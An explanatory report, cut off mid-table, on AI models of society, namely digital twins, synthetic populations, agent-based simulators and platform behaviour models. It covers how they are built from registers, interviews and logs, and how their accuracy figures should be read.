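# AI models of society: how they represent people, what power they give their operators, and how they can be audited and limited

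## What it means for an AI system to model a society

An AI model of society is a computer system that predicts how a group of people will behave, and how their behaviour would change if someone changed their circumstances. The people may be the residents of a country or town, the customers of a company or the patients of a clinic. Simulation is an old tool in transport planning, public health and economics (Luo, Arora and Guirado, *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, 2026). The newer systems draw on large language models, medical and administrative records or the logs of online platforms, and some make predictions about particular individuals. They have also become a business. In July 2026 the start-up Simile, whose clients question simulated consumers instead of commissioning surveys, raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, *Simile raises $200M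 to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, 2026).

### A database, a table of statistics and a world model

Suppose the price of a medicine rises by five dollars in one town. How many people stop taking it, and who stops first?

The local pharmacy's database holds every customer's refill history, so an analyst can use it to list everyone who stopped refilling a prescription last year. But it has no record of how customers respond to the new price, because nobody in the town has paid it yet.

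A table of statistics goes further by summarising what happened when prices rose elsewhere. In 2002 the US Department of Veterans Affairs raised its charge for a 30-day supply of a drug from $2 to $7. *Effect of increased copayments on pharmacy use* covers 149,107 veterans. After the increase, those who paid for all their drugs received 8% fewer supplies a year, relative to veterans who paid nothing, and the drop grew with the number of different medicines a person took. Income also matters. *A systematic umbrella review of the association of prescription drug insurance* includes studies in which higher charges reduced adherence among adults with diabetes and heart failure in the poorest areas.

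An official can use these figures to make a first guess at both halves of the question, but the average doesn't show how a fall is spread across people. If 1,000 residents each collect twelve supplies a year, an 8% fall could mean that 80 of them give up the medicine or that all 1,000 skip about one refill. The veterans in the sample were also all men, and their price rise happened nearly 25 years ago.

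A world model is the part of a system that represents the current state of things and how it changes, so that the system can predict the results of an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the central part as a probability, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which is the chance of each possible next state given the present state s and an action a. For the town, the state might include each resident's income, prescriptions and remaining pills. The action is the price rise, and the next state is the same residents a month later. Feeding that result back in gives the month after, and after twelve rounds an analyst can see how many residents have stopped and in what order. The survey names three properties that distinguish a world model from an ordinary predictor: its predictions depend on the action, it can run forward for many steps, and somebody uses its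 output to make decisions.

Errors build up over successive steps. If a model gets a resident's status right in 98 months out of 100, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of an error-free year is about 78%. Partly for this reason, the experiments in *Social World Models* (2025) predict only one step ahead. One language model drafts an action, another predicts how the other people present might react to it, and the first then revises the draft.

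A useful answer also shows how uncertain it is. The system in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) returns several clusters of possible responses, each with a sample text, a probability and the average outcome within that cluster, plus an optional category for everything else. For the patient at the pharmacy counter, the output might be a 70% chance of paying, 15% of asking for a cheaper substitute, 10% of leaving without the medicine and 5% of something else (these figures are invented). Anyone who saw only the most likely outcome would miss the 10% chance that the patient leaves without the medicine, which is what the question was about.

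### What makes a model of society detailed

A model of society is a world model of a population that is detailed enough to answer "what if" questions about groups or individuals. Much of the research on world models concerns physical systems such as robots and autonomous vehicles, according to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026), and some specialists doubt that the idea applies to whole societies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) accepts social world models of small teams or narrowly specified institutions, but does not count an unconstrained model of a nation as a world model merely because it is large and ambitious.

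The team points out that a society is open to influences from outside the model and that its habits drift, so a pattern from the years before a cheap generic drug arrived may fail afterwards. A society is also reflexive, meaning that people react to predictions about themselves. For example, if a newspaper prints a forecast that hundreds will drop the medicine, the pharmacy may cut its price and spoil the forecast. Different groups also pursue incompatible aims, so even the choice of what to predict is open to dispute. These are good reasons to distrust a large simulator's answers, but companies can still sell them. A buyer or regulator can learn little from a simulator's size and more from its level of detail.

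A model may represent the whole population, groups or individual people. Predicting total sales of the medicine requires only a model of the population. Predicting who stops first requires a model of groups at least, and a pharmacy that wants to telephone people needs a model of individuals. In practice, a model of a group can be treated as a model of one person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that lack data on a patient, substitute data on "patients like" that one, and are then used as if they revealed the individual's own mind.

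People also affect one another. A couple may split one prescription, and one doctor may move fifty patients to a cheaper drug in a week. A model that simulates each resident separately and adds up the results will miss both effects. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) contrasts "digital humans", which are sophisticated simulated individuals, with "digital societies", where interaction produces effects that studying individuals would not reveal.

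The US pharmacy chain CVS Health, a client of Simile, describes four stages of simulation in *The Flight Simulator for Management*: a fixed panel of simulated individuals, then individuals who live through events over time, only then individuals who talk to one another, and finally a whole market or place. The company's work on why patients stop taking their medicines is at the first stage. By its own account, trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked above convenience, and simulated patients who took their medicines irregularly mentioned confusing instructions and anxiety about refill dates in answer to follow-up questions. These findings may well help a company redesign its service, but a ranking of reasons doesn't show how many people would leave if prices rose.

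A model's level of detail also depends on whether it is updated. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (US National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as a model that is constantly updated with data from its real counterpart and informs decisions about that counterpart. Research on simulating people uses the term more loosely, for a simulation of one specific person built from data about them, which may come from a single interview. If a twin was built in 2024 and never updated, it would not reflect that the person lost their job in 2025.

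A forecast and an answer to a "what if" question can look identical. Suppose pharmacy records show that people who pay more for the medicine stop taking it more often. A forecaster can use that pattern to predict who will stop, but it doesn't establish that raising the price makes people stop, since those who paid more may already have had worse insurance and less secure jobs. The veterans' records were informative because some veterans paid nothing throughout, which gave the researchers a comparison group. The standard in *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical field, requires developers to separate forecasts from claims about interventions, both in simulators of whole health systems and in models of single patients.

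### Language models, embeddings and agents

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until these predictions fit a very large body of text. Developers of assistants then add instruction-tuning, which rewards outputs that human raters like. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that instruction-tuning can make a model a worse stand-in for people, because people are often less agreeable than a helpful assistant. They also trace a lack of variety in model outputs to both training and tuning. They cite a 2024 experiment using a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent's number. The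 language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while human choices varied far more and had a median of 17.

A user can describe a person to a model in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) explains how Stanford researchers put the full transcript of a two-hour interview into the prompt and instructed the model to imitate the interviewee. Other prompts give the model a persona to act out, which is a written or coded profile that may not match any real person. If someone wants their data removed, an operator can delete a transcript in a minute, but facts from the training text are harder to remove because they are spread across the weights.

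An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a word, a picture or a customer's purchase history. Similar things get similar lists. Zidan and colleagues describe an early world model that compressed each 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers. A developer can compress ten years of medical records in the same way. Someone may be able to work out a person's income or whether they are pregnant from the list as a whole, even if no number in it is labelled "income" or "pregnant".

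In social simulation, an "agent" is a stand-in for a person, whereas in most current usage the word means an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by booking a flight. Researchers used to give each simulated person a short set of hand-written rules, such as skipping a refill if it costs more than a tenth of the week's income. Stanford HAI notes that such rules make results fairly easy to interpret but oversimplify behaviour and limit the situations an agent can deal with. A language model in the same role can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but it is harder to explain why it responded as it did.

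### Four forms in use

Models trained on official or medical records represent a life as a dated sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, jobs and house moves, and learn which events tend to follow which. *Medical world models in healthcare* describes models of whole populations, in which the state may be the prevalence of a disease or a collection of individual histories, and the actions are policies, allocations of resources or outreach campaigns.

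Population simulators run many digital twins or personas to predict how a population will respond. Simile sells access to one and, Observer reports, hopes one day to represent all eight billion people. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents another, with 8.3 billion persona records. One of its sample questions is how many consumers would still buy a six-pack of soda after a $2 price rise. An automatic check can confirm that each reply contains a decision and a reason, but passing it is no evidence that real shoppers would make the same decisions.

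Online platforms run their own behaviour models. A recommender system predicts what each user is likely to click, rate or buy, and uses those predictions to rank what it offers. Bonagiri and colleagues observe that such a system usually covers behaviour in one domain, such as taste in films, rather than a person's thinking in general. The platform acts on its predictions immediately and sees how users respond, so it can correct them continuously.

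General assistants are the least obvious case. Their developers meant to build something helpful, but the assistants were trained on text from vast numbers of people, and a short prompt can get them to guess how a given kind of person would react. Many assistants also remember their users, and Bonagiri and colleagues consider a chatbot with memory closer to a twin once it builds a long-term picture of someone's beliefs, emotional patterns or vulnerabilities.

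### Operators, represented persons and two kinds of harm

The operator is whoever decides what to ask the model and how to use the answers. The operator may not have built the model. CVS Health, for example, chooses the questions but uses technology supplied by Simile. A represented person is a real person whom the model describes or makes predictions about, whether or not that person supplied data. CVS Health says more than 400,000 participants consented to give answers to the project, but the conclusions also concern customers who never took part. A persona can also be based on a real person. Nearly 600,000 of the million profiles that Li and colleagues released derive from sources such as Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and survey answers, without the names and contact details, although they write that they did not design the records to reconstruct identifiable people.

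The operator of a model and the person it represents are seldom on equal terms. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a patient, Diego, whose clinic tries out treatments on a model of him before trying them on him. Diego never uses the system himself. If he tells his therapist that involving his family would do harm, and the model predicts the opposite, the therapist has to decide which to rely on. If an insurer later obtains the model to estimate whether he will keep up his treatment, the insurer becomes a new operator and creates a new problem for Diego.

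Luo and colleagues distinguish two basic ways in which such simulations do harm: people may misuse an accurate one or believe a wrong one. As an example of misuse, they describe a simulation of how immigrants respond to policy, which a government could use to design better housing and employment support or to find the harshest workable deportation strategy. Greater accuracy helps with either. In the town, a reliable list of who would stop first lets the pharmacy offer those people a discount, but it also lets a seller raise the price only for those who would pay almost anything.

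A model's errors can cause harm even when nobody intends it. If the model wrongly predicts that hardly anyone will stop treatment if the price rises, the council may drop a subsidy and people may go without treatment. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) notes that inaccurate predictions about children's lives can lead to the wrong intervention. It also cites attempts to read criminality or sexuality from faces, which lent credibility to harmful ideas despite being widely discredited. Predictions are hard to check because a town that raises the price never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Luo and colleagues add that a simulation in the policy record can gain authority over time, even if everyone called it provisional at the start, and that later modellers may calibrate against it.

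Remedies for one harm can worsen the other. More data and better validation reduce error but make misuse more rewarding. Tight restrictions on access hinder misuse but also keep out independent researchers who might find the errors. Some cases involve both harms. Suppose the pharmacy trusts a poor prediction of which customers will give up the medicine and stops sending them reminders. Some will then give it up because they weren't reminded, and the company's records will make the prediction look correct.

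## Establishing how the model was built and from what data

What builders put into a model of society largely determines whether it is more likely to mislead its operator or to expose the people it describes. Two systems may give the same forecast for a town where medicine becomes more expensive, even though one contains the residents' actual prescriptions and the other contains invented residents who match the census totals. A vendor's demonstration won't reveal this difference, so an assessor has to ask how the system was built, what it keeps about real people and how it stays up to date. Running costs also matter because they limit how many people an operator can simulate and how often.

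### Registers and medical records

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a model built from two Danish national registers. One lists every taxable income a resident receives, with details such as job type, industry, municipality and working hours. The other lists contacts with hospitals and the diagnoses made there. The registers cover about six million people, but the researchers trained and tested the model on 3,252,086, using entries from 2008 to 2015. They included only people aged 25 to 70 who were living in Denmark at the end of 2015 and had at least twelve income records that year, which excluded anyone with no registered income in 2015.

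The first step turns each register entry into a short "sentence" of tokens. A hospital visit for a broken wrist becomes one token for the diagnosis, one for the type of admission and sometimes one for its urgency. A salary payment becomes three to seven tokens. The researchers divided incomes into 100 levels and merged tens of thousands of diagnosis codes into 704 categories, which left a vocabulary of about 2,000 tokens. Every event also includes the person's age at the time and the number of days since 1 January 2008. The sentences are put in order to represent a person's life as a sequence of up to 2,560 tokens. About 1% of people had longer sequences, so the researchers cut their earliest events.

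In pretraining, the next step, the model learns the general structure of the data before anyone gives it a particular outcome to predict. The software picks 30% of the tokens in a life, hides most of them and adjusts the model's weights until it can predict the picked tokens from the events before and after. The researchers also shuffled events in some lives and trained the model to detect the shuffling. Pretraining produces an embedding of 280 numbers for every token. The researchers did not give the model the order of the income levels, yet after training the embeddings nearest to that of the 59th level were those of the 58th and the 60th.

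The last step is fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a narrower task. The researchers attached a new output layer and trained it to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. The model compresses the record of each person's life into a list of 280 numbers, then converts the list into a probability. With another output layer, the same pretrained model predicted how people would respond to statements such as "I feel that I am an unpopular person", using the answers of 9,794 residents who had taken a personality survey, even though the registers contain nothing about popularity. An operator with a model like this can add a new outcome whenever it can find a few thousand people whose outcomes it already knows, so the outcomes listed in a vendor's brochure are a poor guide to what the system could predict.

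The life sequences, stripped of names, addresses and identity numbers, stay inside Statistics Denmark, which logs all access. The model's weights may also hold some information about real people. The access rules forbid anyone to extract individual data that the model may have memorised, or to use the model for automated decisions about individuals. Deleting a person's sequence would not change the weights, and updating the model would take a new extract from the registers and more training. Running the model takes little computing power, since the network is small compared with a modern language model and scores a person in one pass. The data are harder to obtain. Savcisens and colleagues found that predictions kept improving as they added kinds of record, which gives any operator a reason to ask for more.

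Many models of medical records learn by predicting the next event in a record instead of a hidden one. Foresight, a disputed model of patient records from England's National Health Service, is one of them. Given a diabetes diagnosis, a prescription and a blood test, such a model assigns a probability to every event that could follow. An analyst can draw one of those events, add it to the record and run the model again, repeating these steps to generate an invented future for the patient. life2vec needs a new output layer and new training for each outcome, whereas a next-event model can estimate the probability of any event in its vocabulary without further training. That makes it more useful but also harder to confine to the purpose its builders declared. The analyst can also insert an event that never happened, such as the patient stopping a medicine, but the result is a forecast from past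 records, not evidence of what stopping the medicine would cause.

### Digital twins built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) started from interviews with 1,052 American adults recruited through an online panel. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a 99-question script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study. The team wanted questions written by other researchers so that nobody could suspect them of fitting the interview to their own tests.

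The interviewer reads a question aloud, and speech-recognition software transcribes the reply. A language model then determines whether the reply needs a follow-up. "I am a dentist" fully answers the question about work, but a participant who mentions loving nature as a child in New Hampshire gets a follow-up about favourite trails. Language models tend to handle long transcripts poorly, so the system keeps brief notes on the participant and gives the model those notes plus the last 5,000 characters of conversation. Interviews averaged 82 follow-up questions and 6,491 words of answers from the participant.

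The finished twin is a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, prompted with this transcript and up to four survey questions. Sometimes the transcript already contains the answer, in reply to another question, but more often the model has to infer it. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work.

An assessor can read the personal data here in a document, but a two-hour life story is hard to make anonymous. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms and warned participants of this difficulty, and that later models might infer more from the same words. Participants can have their data removed at any time in the 25 years after the study. Stanford University holds the interviews, and the consent terms allow only academic use. Three of the researchers later co-founded the company Simile. Because those terms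 rule out using these interviews for its twins, a customer should ask which people the twins are based on.

The fees were $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and $30 for a second round, or about $95,000 for the 1,052 people who finished both. After that, the main expense is processing the transcripts, since asking every twin one question means processing nearly seven million words. An operator could probably manage with far less text, because deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy on survey questions by only about two percentage points. This result also matters for data protection, because a company that keeps a two-hour interview about someone's life should be able to explain why 24 minutes of it wouldn't be enough.

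The interviews and the language model behind a twin of this kind can date from different times. Here, the participants gave their interviews in the summer of 2024, but the language model is much newer. Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for an earlier analysis and later switched to Claude Opus 5.5, which changed some of the distortions in the simulated answers even though the interviews were the same. A vendor may likewise replace the model it rents to an operator without the operator noticing.

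The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning. The team took Qwen3.5-27B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would later be tested on. They divided the participants into five groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other four. Fine-tuning predicted the survey answers somewhat better than prompting, but it uses each participant's answers to help predict everyone else's. If a participant withdraws, the team must retrain the adapter to remove that person's influence.

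### Synthetic populations

Developers can't interview a whole nation, so many of them invent people and adjust them until their statistics match those of the real population. The difficulty is choosing which statistics to match. Suppose a town has 100 people, of whom 50 are old and 50 are poor, and only residents who are both will give up the medicine when its price rises. All three towns below match those totals.

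| | Old and poor | Old, not poor | Young and poor | Young, not poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty falls only on the young | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Age and poverty are unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Poverty falls only on the old | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A simulator could match the census perfectly on age and on income and still put the number who give up the medicine anywhere from 0 to 50. In general, if a of n people have one attribute and b have another, the overlap can be as small as a + b − n (or zero, if that is negative) and as large as the smaller of a and b. If 70 of 100 people are old and 60 are poor, the overlap must be between 30 and 60. A developer who draws each attribute separately ends up near the middle row, because doing so assumes that age and poverty are unrelated.

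The software behind MatrAIx, the set of 8.3 billion persona records, draws each record's attributes in order. A record has up to 1,290 attributes, from age bracket and region to risk tolerance and hobbies. Li and colleagues connect them in a dependency graph, a diagram whose arrows show which attributes influence which. The software draws age first, for example, and then education given age. For each possible value, it multiplies three numbers: the value's frequency in the whole population, a factor that raises or lowers that frequency based on the attributes already drawn, and a factor that is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for all others.

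In this example, which uses invented figures, a persona lives in North America and its main language is English. Worldwide, 5% of people speak English natively, 10% fluently, 25% at a basic level and 60% not at all. The adjustment multiplies the first figure by 40, the second by 2 and the third by 0.2, and the rule against impossible combinations sets the last to zero. The resulting weights are 2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, so the persona has an 89% chance of being a native speaker, 9% of being fluent, 2% of having only basic English and 0% of having none.

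Li and colleagues added an arrow to the graph only where a source directly reported how one attribute depends on another. If no chain of arrows connects two attributes, the software draws them independently, as in the middle row of the table. An assessor who wants to know about poor old people should therefore ask whether the graph links age to income, and what source supports that link.

Synthetic records hold no individual's data, but most of the million public records derive from real people. These include 323,438 from Wikipedia biographies, 113,120 from a survey of software developers, 97,915 from the review histories of Amazon customers and 63,532 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Only 355 come from volunteers who answered the project's own survey. For free text such as biographies and reviews, a language model filled in only the attributes that the text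 supported. People with Wikipedia pages and software developers don't represent the general population, so the team chose the 400,000 synthetic records to bring the whole set closer to published figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. Even if the set matched all four totals, it could still have the wrong combinations of these attributes, as in the example of the 100 people.

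The headline number is also a poor measure of how many personas are used. To use one, an operator has to pair its record with a language model and pay for the answer. Li and colleagues ran 18,189 trials, so even if every trial had used a different persona, they would have questioned only about two in every million. They stopped at 24 personas per model for tasks in which a simulated user operates a real application, because of the cost. The records also don't follow people through time, so the developers would have to draw them again from newer statistics to keep up with a changing population.

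*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by giving the model a much smaller task. It contains 500 million synthetic households constructed from survey data, each with 36 fields on matters such as income, spending, assets and debt. A small model, trained on 2.9 million examples of financial answers and household circumstances, picks one option from a fixed list, rather than a general language model writing out what a household would do. A separate ledger then works out the consequences. In the paper's example, a household earns 6,000 yuan a month, has 3,000 in cash and usually spends 5,300. It may put off a purchase of 20,000 yuan or borrow for half or all of it. If it borrows the full sum, the loan covers the purchase, the household ends the month with 3,700 in cash, and repayments begin the month after.

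The system simulated this choice for 12 million households under two sets of conditions and followed each household for twelve months. The run took just under four hours on 14 GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. The ledger is a strength because it prevents simulated households from spending money they don't have. But each household chooses only once under each set of conditions. If its savings run out in month five, the ledger records the shortfall, but the household doesn't reconsider its choice. The households also don't talk to their neighbours.

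### Agents that influence one another

Most current systems in which simulated people talk to one another follow the design of *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 characters in a small simulated town. The researchers wrote a one-paragraph biography for each character, and the software kept a running diary of everything that happened to them. A language model decided what the characters did. Before a character acted, the software searched its diary for entries that were recent, important and relevant to the situation. The model also periodically condensed entries into broader conclusions, which it used to plan the character's day. The researchers told one character that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days the characters passed on invitations, asked one another out and turned up at the right time. The simulation used no data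 about real residents, and the researchers were testing whether the behaviour looked believable, which is a much lower standard than predicting what real people would do.

AgentSociety, from Tsinghua University, applies the idea to a city. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from real maps, a transport simulator and an economy with employers, banks and taxes. Each agent has a list of contacts, with a strength for each tie. It sends messages to agents nearby or in its network, and the recipients may reply, change their plans or alter the tie. An operator can add a supervisor that filters messages or blocks users, to imitate a platform's moderation.

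The system ran 30,000 agents on 24 GPUs, and each round, which represents five minutes of city life, took a little over four minutes. At that rate, a simulated day takes about 20 hours and a simulated year about ten months. To reach even this speed, the researchers used a small language model and short prompts of about 350 tokens per decision. The average interview transcript behind one of the Stanford twins is at least eighteen times as long. A large number of agents also does not by itself mean that they influence one another much. In the fastest run, the 30,000 agents made about 71 calls to the messaging system per round, which is less than one per agent per simulated day.

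Running the language model takes most of the computation, so developers look for ways to use it less. One way is to leave most agents inactive most of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OASIS, a social media simulator, can hold up to a million agents because only some are active at once and not every action needs the model. Another way is to replace the language model with an imitation that takes less computation to run.

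In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) present Light Society, which they used to simulate how opinions on claims such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment" spread through a network of a billion agents. They took 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. For each claim, they gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of about 400,000 encounters in which one person tries to influence another, specifying each person's profile and opinion, and recorded whether the second person changed their mind in the model's reply. They then trained a small neural network to imitate those replies and used it to fill in a table of 900 million entries, covering every pairing of profiles and opinions. When two agents meet in the simulation, the computer looks up the result in this table without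 running either model.

A billion agents share 10,000 profiles, about 100,000 agents to each, and any two agents with the same profile and opinion react identically to the same neighbour. The extra agents allow a larger network but add no knowledge about people. Every new claim needs its own round of questions to the language model and its own table. When the researchers repeated a billion-agent run five times, the results differed by less than a hundredth of a percent. This mostly reflects the averaging out of chance over so many agents, though a buyer could easily mistake it for accuracy. Choices made in building the model affected the results far more. When the simulated people conversed in French instead of Chinese, the share of encounters that altered an opinion changed by up to 4.7 percentage points. On the unemployment claim, the best of five imitations was off from the language model's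 own rate of opinion change by 8.6 points. Guan and colleagues advise treating the output as hypotheses to test on real people.

Prototype methods keep the language model but question only a sample of the agents. In each round, the system in *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) questions representative agents and assigns their answers to agents with similar profiles. Because this could easily erase unusual people, the system always questions the most atypical agents directly. It also questions some of the others to measure how far the borrowed answers are off, and corrects the totals accordingly. For ten million agents over eight rounds, this cut the number of model calls from 80 million to about 210,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) goes further and replaces each agent with a simple formula, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a language model, so that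 a society of any size can run on a laptop for a few dollars.

These savings change who can own a population simulator, but they also add steps between the simulation and real people. In Light Society, a person answered a survey, software turned the answers into a profile, a language model predicted how that profile would react, a small network imitated the predictions, and a table stored the result. Zheng and colleagues say they test whether their shortcut matches a full simulation by the language model, not whether either matches people. A vendor who reports "95% fidelity" may likewise have measured only how closely a shortcut matches the language model.

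### Platforms and personal agents

An online shop can build a behaviour model from its log, without inventing customers or interviewing them. The log records what the site displayed to each account, what the customer clicked and what they bought. A common method resembles the medical next-event models, with products in place of diagnoses and clicks in place of hospital visits. The shop can update a customer's embedding after every visit, and each prediction has to take little compute because one page may require hundreds. Deleting old log entries does not necessarily delete the embedding that the shop computed from them.

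Such a log can't include clicks on products the site never displayed, so part of what looks like a customer's taste reflects the platform's earlier decisions. The data can also be used outside the site where people produced it. The Amazon customers whose review histories became MatrAIx personas were writing about products, and probably few expected a language model to infer their attributes from the reviews.

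Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can see information from many such sites. Fortune, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. What an agent can learn therefore depends mainly on which accounts those are. With access to a mailbox, it could come across receipts, test results, travel plans and letters from friends who never agreed to let it read them. A shop knows that a customer stopped buying the medicine, but an agent might also find the message in which the customer explains why.

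An agent can have access to a user's data without building a model of the user. It could read an email to answer it and keep nothing, or it could add a line to a permanent profile, and the company could also use the text to train later models. These are separate settings, and an assessor should ask for evidence on each. The data is rich enough to build a model of the user. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can predict people's later behaviour well from a record of their everyday computer use, which participants had agreed to share. They propose adding such records to interviews, which would combine what people say about themselves with what they do.

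### What to ask about any such system

An assessor who can't obtain the code can still learn a good deal from written answers to the following questions, provided the developer has to give numbers and dates.

- How many real people does the system draw on, and how many did the developer exclude at each step, for what reason? Those without a steady income or regular contact with a doctor often drop out early.
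- Did these people agree to this use? If they agreed to a survey or wrote a product review, what did the developer tell them, if anything, about simulation?
- Where does information about them sit now? It may be in source files, prompts, embeddings, model weights, logs and backups. If one person withdraws tomorrow, which of these will change, and when?
- How many distinct profiles lie behind the advertised population, and how many of them has anyone ever questioned?
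- For the groups that matter to the decision at hand, did the developer measure how the relevant attributes go together, or only match the totals?
- On what date do the data end? Which version of which language model gives the answers, and who checks the results again when a vendor replaces it?
- Does a full language model produce each answer, or does a smaller imitation, a table or a neighbour's borrowed reply? What did the developer compare each of these with: real people, or another model?
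- How often do the simulated people affect one another in a typical run, and where did the network that connects them come from?
- Can the operator ask about a named individual, or add a new outcome to predict, without the developer's help? What would that cost? If the answer is a few dollars and an afternoon, the operator's promise not to do it is the only safeguard.

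## Measuring how well the model predicts groups and persons

A model of society described as "90% accurate" may contain a great deal of information about the people it represents or almost none. To tell which, a reader needs to know how accurate a simple guess would be on the same questions and how consistently each person answers them.

### Reading an accuracy figure

Park and colleagues report both for their digital twins of 1,052 American adults. Each twin answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on topics such as religion, family and confidence in institutions, and scored a point when it picked the same option as the real person. The researchers withheld the person's answers to these questions from the twin and dropped 27 other questions that overlapped with the interview script. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again and repeated their earlier answers 79.5%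 of the time. This retest agreement is the usual ceiling for judging a simulation.

| Method | Questions right | Share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from an interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model, same inputs | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
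| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column divides each score by 79.5. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone scores 59.3, which is 20.2 points lower. The last column shows the share of those 20.2 points that each method gained. For the twins built from interviews and surveys, that share is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 67%.

The demographic twins, which rely on facts such as age, race and political party, look very different in the two columns. They reach 76% of retest agreement, but the guesser reaches 75% with no information about any individual. The demographic facts therefore close almost none of the gap between the guesser and the person's own retest, whereas a two-hour interview closes half of it. Fine-tuning doesn't make up for the missing information. The open model reached only 62.2% when the researchers trained it on demographic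 facts alone.

Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, did about as well as the best prompted twins. They got 72.6% right using demographics and the participant's other survey answers. But they had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same question, while a prompted twin can answer a question that nobody has yet asked.

A model's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time. People are also less consistent over two years than over two weeks, so the benchmark for predicting next year's answers should be lower than 79.5%.

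The choice of measure can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In a personality test, the demographic twins' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants' scores, where 1 is perfect. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Using interviews and surveys together raised the correlation to 0.86 and cut the error to 0.47. When the participants retook the test two weeks later, their new scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their first scores and differed from them by 0.30 points on average.

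### Commercial claims of 85% to 99%

Dina reports that Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%. In IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026), a vice-president of CVS Health says the company's twins are 85% to 95% accurate when compared with traditional research studies. CVS Health's venture arm has invested in Simile. A buyer can't interpret either range without knowing what the company counted as a match, which can be defined in several ways.

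An accuracy figure may be a share of retest agreement, the rate at which participants repeat their own answers. On that basis the interview twins score 87%, although they get three questions in ten wrong. An earlier version of the Stanford study gave 85%. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) correctly describes that figure as a share of the participants' own consistency, but *AI开始预测人类* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, presents it as plain similarity between the twins' answers and those that people gave two weeks later.

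The company may instead compare totals. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would buy a product, and the twins also include 60 buyers, but chosen at random. The total is right, but on average only 52 twins match their own customer. Comparing percentages also makes high scores easy to get. Imam measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the published result. A forecaster who assumes that every group answers exactly like its whole country has an error of 5.6% on his held-out questions. A vendor could advertise that forecast as "94% accurate", even though it contains no information specific to any group.

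A model can also match a survey and miss what people do. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a test by Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations using data such as purchases. The accounting firm EY had asked people whether they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, and 82% said yes. The real rate is 20% to 30%, according to Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh. Aaru put the question to its simulated respondents without seeing the survey's results, and roughly 40% said yes. A simulation that reproduced the survey perfectly would have scored 100% when compared with traditional research, but missed the real rate by more than 50 points. Aaru's figure was closer but still 10 to 20 points too high, and this account of the test comes from the company itself.

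Some percentages measure only whether a persona stays in character, which it can do without resembling any real person. 虎嗅网 reports that the personas of MatrAIx kept to their assigned character in 91.5% of cases, in 400 controlled trials.

### Eight distortions

A set of twins can misrepresent the population even if each twin answers most questions correctly. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulations, and compared twins built from demographic facts with twins built from interviews and surveys.

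| Distortion | Demographic twins | Interview-and-survey twins | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
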